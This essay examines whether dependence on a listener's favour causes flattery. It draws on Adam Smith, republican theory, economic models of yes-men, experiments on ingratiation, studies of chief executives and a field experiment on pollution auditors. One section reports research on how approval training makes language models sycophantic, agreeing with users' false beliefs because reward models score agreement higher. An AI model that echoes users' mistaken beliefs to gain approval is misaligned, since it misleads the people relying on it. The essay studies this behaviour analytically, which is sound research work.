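The Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith explained how people could get their dinners without pleasing a patron. In Book I of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he writes that an animal can get what it wants from a person or another animal only by winning their favor. A puppy fawns on its mother, and a spaniel performs for its master at dinner. People do the same when they have no other way to get what they want. But in a large society everyone needs the help of many others, and a lifetime is hardly long enough to befriend a few.

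People therefore offer something in exchange. The butcher, the brewer and the baker supply a man's dinner because it is in their interest, so he appeals to that instead of their kindness. Smith adds that only a beggar chooses to depend mainly on other people's goodwill, and even a beggar buys most of what he needs with the money they give him.

In this argument, needing something is different from depending on someone's favor to get it. The butcher's customer needs food as much as the spaniel does, but he has money, which the butcher wants whether or not the customer flatters him. People have to fawn when they need something, have nothing to trade for it, and can get it only from a person who is free to refuse.

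In Book III, Smith uses a similar argument to explain how great landowners lost their power. Before there was much trade, a lord could do little with his surplus except feed people, sometimes hundreds of them. They could give him nothing of equal value in return, so they had to obey him. Once merchants and manufacturers offered him luxuries, he spent his income on those instead. His money may have supported as many people as before, but it now made up only a small part of each one's living. A tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is obliged to all of them but does not depend absolutely on any one.

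If a hatter has a hundred customers who each spend the same amount, losing one costs him one percent of his sales, whereas a retainer who loses his only lord loses all his income. The hatter can therefore tell one customer that his poems are bad without risking his livelihood.

Smith's passage in Book III is about obedience, and it implies less flattery only when combined with his passage about fawning. Even then, the tradesman no longer needs to flatter but can still gain by it. A hatter who tells a customer that an ugly hat suits him risks little and may sell the hat. Having many customers protects him from one man's whims, but if nearly all of them like compliments, habitual candor could still lose him most of his trade.

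Smith did not trace all flattery to dependence either, if Kapust reads him correctly. In Tillyris's summary of Kapust's reading, Smith saw flattery as a product of natural sociability, including sympathy and a wish for mutual agreement. Kapust compares him with Bernard Mandeville, an earlier writer on commerce and morals, who thought flattery came from a desire to control other people and to confirm our own worth. Someone who does not depend on the listener's favor could have any of these motives.

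### The kind master

The historian Quentin Skinner, in *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998), and the philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), revived an idea of freedom with roots in republican Rome. On this view, a person is unfree if he lives at another's discretion, even if the other never interferes with him. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master lets him do as he likes but could change his mind at any time, and no law would stop him. The slave knows this, so he tries to keep the master's goodwill by watching his moods, holding back unwelcome opinions and flattering him.

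According to Diogenes Laertius, Dionysius made an old version of the argument to Aristippus by reciting two lines of Sophocles, in which anyone who goes to a prince's court becomes the prince's slave, even if he was born free. Aristippus changed the ending so that a man who arrives free is no slave. He thought freedom depended on character. A republican would side with Dionysius, because the prince has the same power over a courtier however proud the courtier is.

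A host's kindness might not be enough to make his dependents frank. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that a frank remark about the poems will turn a kind host against the speaker. A dependent guest who would then lose a living worth a thousand dinners loses ten dinners on average by being frank, while a comfortable guest who would lose only twenty pleasant evenings loses a fifth of an evening on average. Both losses shrink as the host's kindness becomes more certain, and they disappear if the guests know that nothing they say can change it. So the argument applies to a kind master's dependents only as far as they doubt that his kindness will last, or that his heir will share it.

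Rich people can be in this position too. Pliny the Younger was a wealthy Roman senator, but an emperor could ruin a senator or have him killed. In AD 100, Pliny thanked the emperor Trajan in a long speech of praise. Kapust finds in the speeches of Cicero and Pliny an ideal in which friendship without flattery between ruler and subjects makes great inequality acceptable. But a senator might tell an emperor that friendship has replaced flattery because it is true or because he is afraid, and we can't tell which from the speech alone.

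### Flattery of the people

Powerful people also flatter those below them. *Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory* recounts Aristotle's observation that tyrannies and extreme democracies both honor flatterers. Tyrants honor obsequious companions, and the people honor demagogues. Plato said that a tyrant has to flatter the worst of his subjects. These examples seem to contradict an explanation of flattery based on poor guests and rich hosts.

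They contradict it only if dependence means low rank. In the *Republic*, Plato imagines a god carrying a rich man off to a desert with his family, his property and his fifty or more slaves. At home the man had nothing to fear from the slaves, because the whole city would have come to his aid. In the desert nobody will, so he has to fawn on some of them and promise them their freedom. He is as rich as before, but his life now depends on their goodwill. The case shows how someone can flatter his inferiors because he depends on them, though it is imaginary and so is not evidence of how masters behave.

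Demagogues are harder to classify, because a politician who would be ruined without his office depends on the voters, while a rich one like Alcibiades flatters them for gain.

According to Tillyris's summary of Kapust, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought monarchies were less open to flattery than assemblies, where speakers compete for private gain. Smith thought that having many customers made a tradesman more independent. These views are compatible because customers decide separately, so a hatter who offends one keeps the others, whereas an assembly decides together, and an orator who offends the majority loses the vote.

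Writers who complain about flattery of the people are often attacking their opponents. When Americans debated whether to ratify the Constitution in 1787 and 1788, the Federalists accused the Anti-Federalists of flattering local prejudices, and the Anti-Federalists accused the Federalists of tempting the public with a romantic future of greatness and empire. Such accusations are good evidence that "flatterer" was a useful insult, but weaker evidence that either side flattered more than the other.

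### Cunning and dependent flatterers

Kapust distinguishes cunning flatterers, who seek profit, from dependent flatterers, whose social position is precarious. He objects less to the dependent ones, because deference can protect people from those who dominate them. His distinction roughly matches the one between flattery for gain and flattery from need, though one person can be both kinds of flatterer, as Lucian's scholar was at different times.

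He borrows from the political scientist James Scott, who contrasted what subordinates say in front of the powerful with what they say among themselves. If a tenant praises his landlord's poems at the manor but makes fun of them at the tavern, the difference is good evidence that he praises them because the landlord is listening. Someone who heard him only at the manor couldn't learn this. Even hearing both wouldn't show whether the tenant fears eviction or hopes for lower rent.

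Kapust concludes that flattery can be a weapon of the weak, but Tillyris thinks Kapust shows only that less powerful people sometimes use it. Cicero, Pliny, Castiglione's courtier and the traders in Smith and Mandeville all had some power, and none lived in servitude. Tillyris also objects that Kapust's book discusses only white men and leaves out the narratives of slaves and women as well as Black and feminist political thought.

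The omission also matters for the dependence thesis, whose weak form is about degrees of dependence. A slave whose owner could sell him the next morning depended on favor far more than any senator or hired scholar. If the weak form is right, and other things are equal, narratives by former slaves should describe more flattery in front of the master than Lucian found at Roman dinner tables.

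## Formal models of speakers rewarded for pleasing a judge

The fall of Perseus changed several things at once for his companions. In a mathematical model, a researcher can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. This can show what an explanation predicts and which parts of the explanation the prediction depends on, though it can't show how people behave. Economists have built such models for workers who report to the manager who sets their pay, and computer scientists have built one for language models trained on approval.

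### A worker who reports to his manager

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why workers conform to their supervisors' opinions, and it does not assume that supervisors are vain. A firm wants a worker to put effort into researching a question, but it relies on his supervisor's subjective judgment of his work. If she pays him more when his answer is close to her own view, he has a reason to do careful research, because it brings him nearer to the truth and her view is probably near the truth too. But he also has a reason to find out what she thinks and tell her that.

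*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic version. A boss needs to estimate a number. Her worker can get a noisy signal of it, which becomes more accurate the harder he works, and she has a noisier estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, she can reward him only for coming close to her estimate. He can then earn a good reward by working to guess her estimate, even though that work doesn't help her.

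Suppose the number is the best price for a new lamp. The worker's research points to $20, but from a remark in the corridor he gathers that the manager has about $16 in mind. Let v be the average squared error of his research, m that of the manager's estimate, and h that of his impression of her estimate. Assume that the errors are independent and bell-shaped, that nobody knows anything else about the right price, and that his pay falls with the squared distance between his report and her estimate. His best report is then

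report = (1 − w) × research + w × impression, where w = (v + m) / (v + m + h)

In effect, he is predicting her estimate. He can predict it from his research with an error of v + m, since either of them may have missed the right price, or from his impression of her estimate with an error of h. If v = 1, m = 4 and h = 5, the two predictions are equally good, so he reports their average, $18. Lucian's candidate was trying to reduce h when he kept his eyes on the great man's face.

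The manager already knows her own estimate, so she has no use for the worker's imprecise impression of it and wants only the $20 from his research. If she knows how he shades his reports toward her estimate, she can double the figure he gives her and subtract her estimate, but the error in his impression remains. This leaves her with a version of his research whose average squared error is 6 instead of 1.

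### Effort against honesty

The remark in the corridor also weakens the worker's incentive to work. A small improvement in his research now earns him only a quarter, or (1 − w)², of what it would earn if he had no idea what the manager thought. She can restore his effort by making his pay fall four times as fast with distance. But w does not depend on that rate, so he will still shade his reports by half no matter how much money is at stake.

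A fixed wage gives him no reason to shade his report, so suppose he tells the truth. He also has no reason to work, so he offers whatever he happens to know about lamps. If this casual guess has an average squared error of 3, the manager learns more from it than from the diligent, shaded report, which still had an error of 6 after she corrected it. If the guess has an error of 20, she does better to pay him for agreeing with her and accept the shading. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to avoid incentive contracts altogether to keep its workers honest. He also expects the pressure to conform to make decisions more centralized, presumably because a manager has less reason to consult people who repeat her opinion.

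Topel and Prendergast (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, recommend similar caution where supervisors have favorites. Firms in their model make pay less sensitive to performance, hand out rewards by bureaucratic rules and tie wages to jobs, even though they know the rules will sometimes give the wrong result. Lucian's scholar, who got hints of presents instead of a salary, lacked this protection. Competition can also push employees to agree too much with preconceived notions, as Nyman and Cummins find in their study of a contest in which employees use private information to make an investment decision. Separate contracts for each employee reduce the problem.

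Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a firm can get both effort and truthful reports from a worker through what they call integrity contracts. In the lamp example, the manager might do this by asking for two figures, the result of the worker's research and his impression of her view. She would then combine them herself with the formula and pay him by how close the combined figure comes to her estimate. Lying couldn't earn him more, because the formula already makes the best use of what he knows, though some lies would earn him just as much. If he told the truth, she would learn that his research pointed to $20. But she would need to know how reliable his impression was, and few workers would want to write down a guess at their boss's private opinion.

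Prendergast's result holds even for risk-neutral workers, who value an extra dollar equally whether they are hungry or rich. Such a worker shades his report only for gain, not out of need in the sense that matters for the dependence thesis. His manager would pay for the truth if she could recognize it, and she doesn't enjoy hearing her own opinion repeated. If she could wait to see how the lamp sold, she could base his pay on the sales.

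### A manager who likes agreement

*Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses don't behave like the boss in this model. A boss who wanted independent research would hide her opinion until the last moment and keep her workers from comparing notes. If she announced her opinion first, h would be zero, w would be 1, and the worker would repeat it. Yet bosses who have yes-men typically make their opinions clear and encourage their subordinates to talk to one another.

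The post suggests two reasons. Such bosses may want to display dominance, or they may have bosses of their own who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. In either case the manager gains from agreement itself, so the worker's conformity is no longer an unintended side effect of how she measures his effort.

Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, build the manager's liking for agreement into their model. She tells the worker her opinion on some question, and he then tells her his. The closer his stated opinion is to hers, the more she tends to care about his pay. She reports on his performance to the firm and can exaggerate it, but the firm makes its own observation and fines her when the two differ. The worker bears a cost for misstating his opinion, which grows with the square of the distance from what he really thinks.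 His best choice is

stated opinion = (k × manager's opinion + (1 + c) × own opinion) / (k + 1 + c), where k = t² / λ

Here t is the weight of the manager's report in the worker's pay, λ is the size of her fine for bias, and c is the cost of his effort. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, the worker's opinion is 0.2, the manager's is 0.8, and c and λ both equal 1. If her report doesn't affect his pay, he says 0.2. If t is 1, he says 0.4, and if t is 2 and his effort stays the same, he says 0.6.

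The worker's pay can also depend on the firm's own observation. Giving that observation more weight makes him work harder. It also makes him slightly more candid, because misstating an opinion is assumed to be more burdensome for someone who works harder. This fits Adam Smith's argument about customers, since income that doesn't depend on one person's favor weakens the incentive to echo that person's opinion. The size of t affects his candor only if the manager likes agreement. If his stated opinion didn't affect how much she cared about his pay, he would say 0.2 however much weight her report had.

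### How approval training changes the odds

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze a speaker that needs no plans or wishes. They begin with a language model before approval training, which gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. If training perfectly maximizes the average score minus the usual penalty for drifting, the result for each answer is

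new probability = starting probability × e^(βr) / Z

where r is the answer's score from the reward model and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues use β for optimization pressure and write the price of drifting as 1/β, so here a larger β means more pressure, not less.

If one answer scores one point higher than another, training with β = 1 multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7, and training with β = 2 multiplies them by about 7.4. In this model, training changes how often answers appear, but an answer that had no chance before training still has none afterward.

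Now let A equal 1 when an answer agrees with a false belief that the user has expressed, and 0 when it corrects the belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and here it is taken over the answers the starting model would give. So training makes the model more sycophantic on a prompt exactly when the average exponential weight of the agreeing answers is higher than that of the correcting ones. The proof isn't specific to flattery. If A marked answers that rhyme, the same formula would show whether training produced more rhymes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same logic to distortions caused by the raters' state, regardless of what the user believes.

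Under weak pressure the formula becomes simpler:

change in the rate of agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

The reward gap is the average score of answers that agree with the false belief minus the average score of answers that correct it, and p is the rate of agreement before training. The product p × (1 − p) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always agrees or almost always corrects. Training therefore has little effect on a model that almost always corrects the false belief.

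### An example with constant rewards

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim 30 percent of the time. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers get the same score and all correcting answers get another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the agreeing score minus the correcting score.

Before training, the odds that the model agrees are 3 to 7. With β = 2 and a gap of +0.5, training multiplies these odds by e, or about 2.72, to give 8.15 to 7, so the model now agrees about 54 percent of the time. If the gap is −0.5, training divides the odds by 2.72, and the rate drops to about 14 percent. The table gives the rates for other amounts of pressure.

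| Pressure (β) | Gap of +0.5 | No gap | Gap of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 30% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 30% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 30% | 5% |

Knowledge is a limited defense. With a gap of +0.5, a model that starts out agreeing only 1 percent of the time would agree less than 3 percent of the time if β = 2, but 60 percent of the time if β = 10.

When scores vary within each group, strong pressure can reverse the effect of weak pressure. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a case in which a few answers score very high. For instance, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, unusually well put, scores 3. The average correction scores 0.3, so the average gap is +0.7 in favor of agreement. With β = 0.5, agreement rises from 30 to about 34 percent. With β = 2, it falls to 7 percent, because exponential weighting makes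 the few excellent corrections outweigh all the other answers. The average gap is a reliable guide only when the pressure is weak or the scores within each group are fairly uniform.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The reward model learns its scores from people's comparisons, so the gap between its scores for agreeing and correcting answers must come from comparisons between the two kinds. A rater's choice between two answers that both agree with the user gives no evidence about whether agreement is better than correction.

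In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. A gap of +0.5 means that raters pick the agreeing answer about 62 times in 100. With β = 2, this mild preference is enough to move the model in the example from 30 to 54 percent.

Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that the agreeing answer wins in each mixed pair, then average the results. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the reward gap. Its sign can differ from what a simple count of wins would suggest. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat any correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of the comparisons overall, but the average log odds is about −0.09, so training under weak pressure would reduce agreement.

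Real reward models don't fit preferences exactly, but Shapira and colleagues show that a large enough bias among the raters still produces a positive gap. If every preference for a mixed pair, real or predicted, lies between 10 and 90 percent, and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, any bias above about 0.22 on the logarithmic scale is enough.

This bias favors whatever the user seems to believe, so it doesn't cancel out when the data contain users on both sides of a question. A reward model can learn to give high scores for agreeing with a user who thinks a tax is too high and for agreeing with one who thinks it is too low. This is closer to what people usually mean by flattery than a fixed political slant would be. But a positive gap doesn't prove that raters enjoy agreement, because raters who share a user's mistake will also prefer the answer that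 repeats it. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled rating makes models more sycophantic.

### A test on public reward models

To find out how often such gaps occur, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from public collections and added a user's tentative opinion. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, then says, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other conversations, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

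For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

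The reward models therefore scored correction higher on most of the prompts. If the gaps in the worked example occurred in about these proportions, +0.5 on 35 percent of prompts and −0.5 on the rest, training with β = 2 would lower the overall rate of agreement slightly, from 30 to 28 percent. Whether approval training makes a model more sycophantic overall thus depends on the sizes of the gaps and the starting rate on each prompt, as well as the share of prompts with a positive gap.

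The measurement also has a weakness that Shapira and colleagues point out. Because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, the agreeing ones may sound more encouraging or less hesitant, and the reward models may score that tone higher whatever the answer says. The study did not control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt is also odd, since the user suggests "Blue" as the answer to "What is your favorite color?", and agreeing with that is not clearly an error.

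They next tested whether the gap predicts how selection affects agreement. In best-of-N, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger selection. If a model agrees 30 percent of the time and writes four answers, at least one will agree 76 percent of the time. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the reward model will pick an agreeing answer whenever there is one. In the opposite extreme, it will pick one only when all four answers agree, which happens less than 1 percent of the time.

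As predicted, the selected answers became more sycophantic as N grew on prompts with a positive gap, and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap. These answers came from a different model than the answers used to measure the gaps, and nobody had instructed it to agree or to correct. This makes it less likely that the gaps were merely a product of the special instructions. Still, the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the answers, so some match was to be expected.

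Shapira and colleagues also compared a fine-tuned model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, and the later version was more sycophantic. A single pair of models isn't enough to tell which part of the training was responsible. None of these tests changed the raters' choices to see whether the gap changed too, so the link between the two rests on the proofs.

The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and training that finds the exact optimum for each prompt separately. Real networks use the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of agreement that earns reward on one question may spread to others where it doesn't. The formulas leave out this spread, though they can be used to calculate a penalty on agreement that would offset the amplification. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rival model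 in which the speaker itself mistakes agreement for correctness, and feedback on its own answers sustains the mistake.

### Dependence and taste

Comparing these models to patrons and their dinner guests is an interpretation, since neither the economists nor Shapira and colleagues set out to explain patronage. On the most natural reading, β resembles the strength of a guest's dependence, because it determines how far he shifts his speech toward whatever the host rewards, and the reward gap resembles the host's taste. On this reading, the weak form of the dependence thesis, that more dependence brings more flattery, holds only where the host rewards flattery. Where he rewards correction, more dependence brings more candor, as Machiavelli hoped it would for a prince's advisers.

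With constant rewards, the outcome depends only on the pressure β multiplied by the gap. A pressure of 2 with a gap of 0.5 has the same effect as a pressure of 1 with a gap of 1. By analogy, desperate guests with a mildly vain host might praise his poems as often as comfortable guests with a very vain one, and an observer could not distinguish the two cases by counting compliments.

The comparison fits gain better than need. A high β means behavior responds strongly to reward, but a guest may respond strongly out of hunger or greed. Prendergast's risk-neutral worker responds to pay without needing it, and developers choose the pressure in training. These models therefore can't show that need leads to flattery beyond what gain explains.

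They also don't test the strong form of the thesis. In the row of the table where β is zero, the model still agrees with the false claim 30 percent of the time. This may be simple error, or the model may have learned from its training text that people often agree with each other to be pleasant. Shapira and colleagues take the starting rate as given, so their formulas can't distinguish between these explanations.

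## Experiments and field studies of flattery among people

In the formal models, a speaker moves toward his listener's opinion because the listener controls a reward. In the early 1960s, the social psychologist Edward Jones began testing whether people do the same. He studied ingratiation, which includes flattery, agreeing with someone's opinions and other ways of winning a particular person's liking. His definition, quoted in *Please Like Me*, describes "strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other". One reason for the word "illicitly" is that the aim usually has to stay hidden, since a flatterer who admitted what he wanted would probably not get it.

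### A supervisor who can still be influenced

Jones, Kenneth Gergen, Peter Gumpert and John Thibaut published the most relevant of these experiments in 1965. Students worked under a supervisor who would evaluate their performance. Some believed he had already settled how he would judge their answers, while others believed he could still decide as he went along. The experimenters also varied whether he seemed to care more about getting along with people or getting work done. When the students exchanged opinions with him, they agreed with him most if they believed his judgment was still open and he seemed to value getting along.

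Students under the two kinds of supervisor presumably wanted a good evaluation equally badly, but agreeing with the supervisor could help only one group get one. Because the experimenters assigned the students to supervisors, the result is good evidence that a listener's discretion can cause people to agree with him.

The study also shows that a supervisor's discretion isn't enough to cause flattery. Students had less reason to echo the opinions of a supervisor who was free to judge but cared mainly about output. The same holds in the model of approval training.

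However, the students didn't depend on the supervisor as a poor guest depends on his host. They wanted a good result in a laboratory task, but they didn't need one to pay their rent. The experiment therefore varied the chance of gain without testing the effect of need.

### Rank among naval cadets

Two years earlier, Jones, Gergen and Robert Jones had studied real differences in rank. They paired older and younger students in a naval officer training program and had them exchange written opinions and self-descriptions. They told some pairs to aim at getting along and others to aim at being accurate. The younger cadets agreed with their seniors more than the seniors agreed with them, especially about the Navy. But seniors told to get along also changed what they wrote, for instance by describing themselves more modestly.

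The cadets' ranks were real, so the experimenters could not assign them at random. An older cadet knew more about the Navy, and a freshman who adopted his view of naval matters may have been learning from him. The experimenters did control which cadets were told to get along, so that comparison is cleaner. It shows that people of either rank adjust what they say when they want to be liked, which juniors' dependence alone does not easily explain.

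*Social Expectancy And Self-Presentation In A Status Hierarchy* (Gergen and Taylor, 1969) compared people of high and low status in groups that emphasized either productivity or solidarity. When nobody had told them what their partner expected, low-status people described themselves more favorably if the goal was productivity and more humbly if it was solidarity. High-status people described themselves in much the same way under both goals.

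This is some evidence that people in a weak position pay more attention to what the situation rewards. The low-status subjects boasted under one goal, so they did not simply become more humble. Yet when Gergen and Taylor did tell people what their partner expected, high-status subjects in the solidarity groups conformed as well. Only the high-status subjects in the productivity groups presented themselves contrary to expectations.

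### The ingratiator's dilemma

Jones saw that dependence makes flattery more tempting but also less believable, a problem he called the ingratiator's dilemma. A lieutenant whose promotion depends on one captain has a strong reason to praise the captain's seamanship, and the captain knows it. The captain would learn more from the same compliment if it came from a visiting admiral, who has no reason to flatter him. Plutarch's clever flatterer avoids this dilemma by hiding his needs.

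The dilemma complicates any test of the weak form of the dependence thesis. Suppose a favor is worth 10 units to a comfortable speaker and 30 to a needy one. If the listener believes the comfortable speaker's praise 60 percent of the time and the needy speaker's 15 percent of the time, a compliment is worth an average of 6 units to the comfortable speaker and 4.5 to the needy one. The needy speaker therefore has less reason to flatter despite valuing the favor more, and a researcher who counted compliments might conclude that need makes people candid.

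*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) cites research by Jones and by the psychologist Roos Vonk in which people readily recognized ingratiation toward others but were slower to see it when they were the target. The paper also describes how corporate leaders make their praise less obvious. A manager may first mention a political party or religious organization that he and the listener both belong to, or present a compliment as a request for advice.

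Gordon, in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined the results of 69 studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of people's performance and a significantly larger one on how much others liked them. The effects depended on the tactic, how transparent it seemed, whether they were addressing a superior, a subordinate or an equal, and whether the person judging them was the target or an onlooker. Evidence about careers is less consistent. *Upward Ingratiation Outside the Workplace and Supervisor's Human Resource Decisions* contrasts research in which ingratiation helped subordinates rise with research in which it had no significant effect on promotion.

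These findings are about whether flattery brings rewards, and a tactic that does so on average will tempt people who don't need the reward as well as those who do. They also show that suspicion doesn't always protect the listener. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which flattery from a computer pleased people even when they recognized it was insincere.

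### Chief executives and independent boards

A company's board of directors sets its chief executive's pay and can dismiss him. But he may have little to fear from directors who joined the board during his tenure or who let him chair it. As a board becomes more independent, he has to rely more on the goodwill of people he doesn't control.

*Board games* (Westphal, 1998) combined company records with a survey of chief executives and outside directors at 221 large and medium-sized American corporations. Where changes in structure had made the board more independent of management, chief executives had more reason to court its members and engaged in more ingratiation and persuasion toward them. These efforts offset the effects of greater independence on corporate strategy and on the chief executive's pay.

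Chief executives look more like patrons than like hungry guests, and their behavior in this study resembles that of Plato's rich man in the desert. The study is useful evidence that people of high rank flatter too, but weaker evidence about the role of need, because most chief executives could lose their jobs without going hungry.

Westphal's finding is an association, and it doesn't rule out two other explanations. Shareholders may demand more independent directors because a company is doing badly, and a chief executive in trouble may try to charm his board whether or not it is independent. New directors may also be strangers to him, and people often take more care to be agreeable with strangers than with old friends.

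The data that Park and colleagues later collected on 451 chief executives show a similar pattern. Chief executives with more independent boards tended to flatter and agree with outside directors more, with a correlation of 0.22 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation is modest, and it comes from comparing different companies rather than following one company through a change. Westphal also took part in both studies, so the later one isn't a fully independent replication.

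Westphal and Bednar (2008), in *The Pacification of Institutional Investors*, extended the argument to fund managers, whose large shareholdings let them press for changes in a company. They proposed that chief executives, though powerful themselves, respond to the fund managers' power over them with ingratiation and persuasion, which discourage the managers from using it.

A better test would use a change that companies didn't choose, such as the rule that required companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ to have a majority of independent directors starting in 2004. Kim and Lu compared the companies that the rule affected with other companies over the same period. Chief executives at the affected companies filled more of the top jobs with people who had been hired or promoted during their own tenure, or who had worked with them before.

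Kim and Lu found that a chief executive who loses control of his board can also respond by surrounding himself with managers who owe him their positions. If dependence encourages flattery, he may flatter the directors above him while hearing more flattery from the managers below. Kim and Lu did not measure flattery, so they can't confirm Westphal's result.

### Who flatters a chief executive

In January 2001, Park and colleagues sent surveys to the heads of 1,350 randomly selected American companies with more than $100 million in sales, and 42 percent replied. They also surveyed directors and top managers who dealt with these chief executives, and 3,135 answered. Over the previous year, these directors and managers had, on average, complimented the chief executive 3.64 times in a way that slightly exaggerated his insight on a strategic issue, and agreed with him 3.31 times on such an issue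 without fully sharing his opinion.

The chief executives' own counts of the compliments they received closely matched their colleagues' counts, even though people might be expected to understate this kind of behavior. Much of the flattery was subtler than a plain lie. One manager told a chief executive that he had done a nice job leading his company through a difficult period, but did not mention that the whole industry had been recovering at the time.

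Chief executives with high social standing received more flattery. Park and colleagues measured standing by seats on corporate and nonprofit boards, elite education, the quality of the companies whose boards they sat on, and membership in exclusive clubs. A well-connected chief executive can recommend people for board seats and other desirable positions, so his favor is worth more. The relation was especially strong when the people around him had low standing.

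Park and colleagues explain this last result by gain, though it looks like support for the weak form of the dependence thesis. They argue that the further a person stands below the chief executive, the more that person can gain from the chief executive's help. In their analysis, the speaker's low standing had no statistically significant relation to flattery by itself, only in combination with the listener's high standing. People with few connections flattered more when the listener had many to offer. "Low standing" is relative here, since the speakers were directors and top managers of substantial companies.

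Most of them also didn't work for the chief executive they flattered. His subordinates were a small part of the sample, and the relation between standing and flattery held for both subordinates and outsiders. Outsiders could hope for his recommendation, but he could not fire them. The strong form of the thesis, that people flatter only when they depend on the listener's favor, doesn't easily explain why prosperous directors of other companies so often admitted to exaggerated praise.

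According to Kellogg Insight (2008), an earlier survey by Westphal and Ithai Stern found that managers were 64 percent more likely to join a board on which the chief executive already served if, over twelve months, they challenged his opinion one fewer time, complimented his insight two more times and did him one personal favor. Managers who were women or members of ethnic minorities had to ingratiate themselves more than white men did to gain such appointments. People who have to flatter more for the same reward may seem more eager to please when they are only facing worse terms.

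Chief executives who received more flattery rated their own judgment and leadership higher relative to their colleagues' private ratings, and when their companies did badly, the overconfident ones changed strategy less. Poor results then tended to persist, which made dismissal more likely. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was only 0.24, however. Overconfidence may also attract flattery, but the results held when Park and colleagues controlled for earlier overconfidence in 313 cases where they had the data.

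Two other findings complicate Plutarch's account. Colleagues privately rated flattered chief executives no better or worse than others, so merit does not explain who received the praise. Flattered chief executives also received about as much bad news about performance, competitors and strategy as others did. Their colleagues evidently reported the facts but exaggerated their confidence in the chief executive who had to interpret them.

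### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of the studies of executives assigned dependence at random. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer by changing who chose and paid pollution auditors. It concerned false reports rather than praise, but the auditors faced a version of the guest's problem, because an unwelcome report could lose them the goodwill of the person who paid them.

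Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers compared auditors' readings with those that independent engineering colleges took at the same plants, usually within a few weeks.

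Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. Independent readings showed that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the independent ones. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits.

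The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that plants in the old system reported paying.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

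False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to roughly 5 percent. The plants also polluted less, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. But the auditors still weren't entirely honest. For suspended particles, 39 percent of their readings in the new system fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the independent readings.

Duflo and colleagues tested the parts of the reform as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the plants in the new system when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that this pay had a separate effect. But it began for all of those plants at once, so the timing is the only evidence. The old fee was often too low to cover the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors may have invented numbers to save money as well as to please their clients. These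 uncertainties limit what we can predict from the experiment about reforms that change only one part, such as who rates an AI model's answers.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limits when working under the new system. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' reports with the independent readings, the estimate was in the same direction but less certain.

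If financial strain had made the firms dishonest, the money from the better-paid audits should have made them more honest with all their clients. But the same firms went on reporting more favorably for plants that had hired them, so Duflo and colleagues conclude that higher income alone does not explain the improvement. Although an audit firm differs from a person in need, the result suggests that relieving a speaker's need may change little if the listener can still reward him for a pleasing answer.

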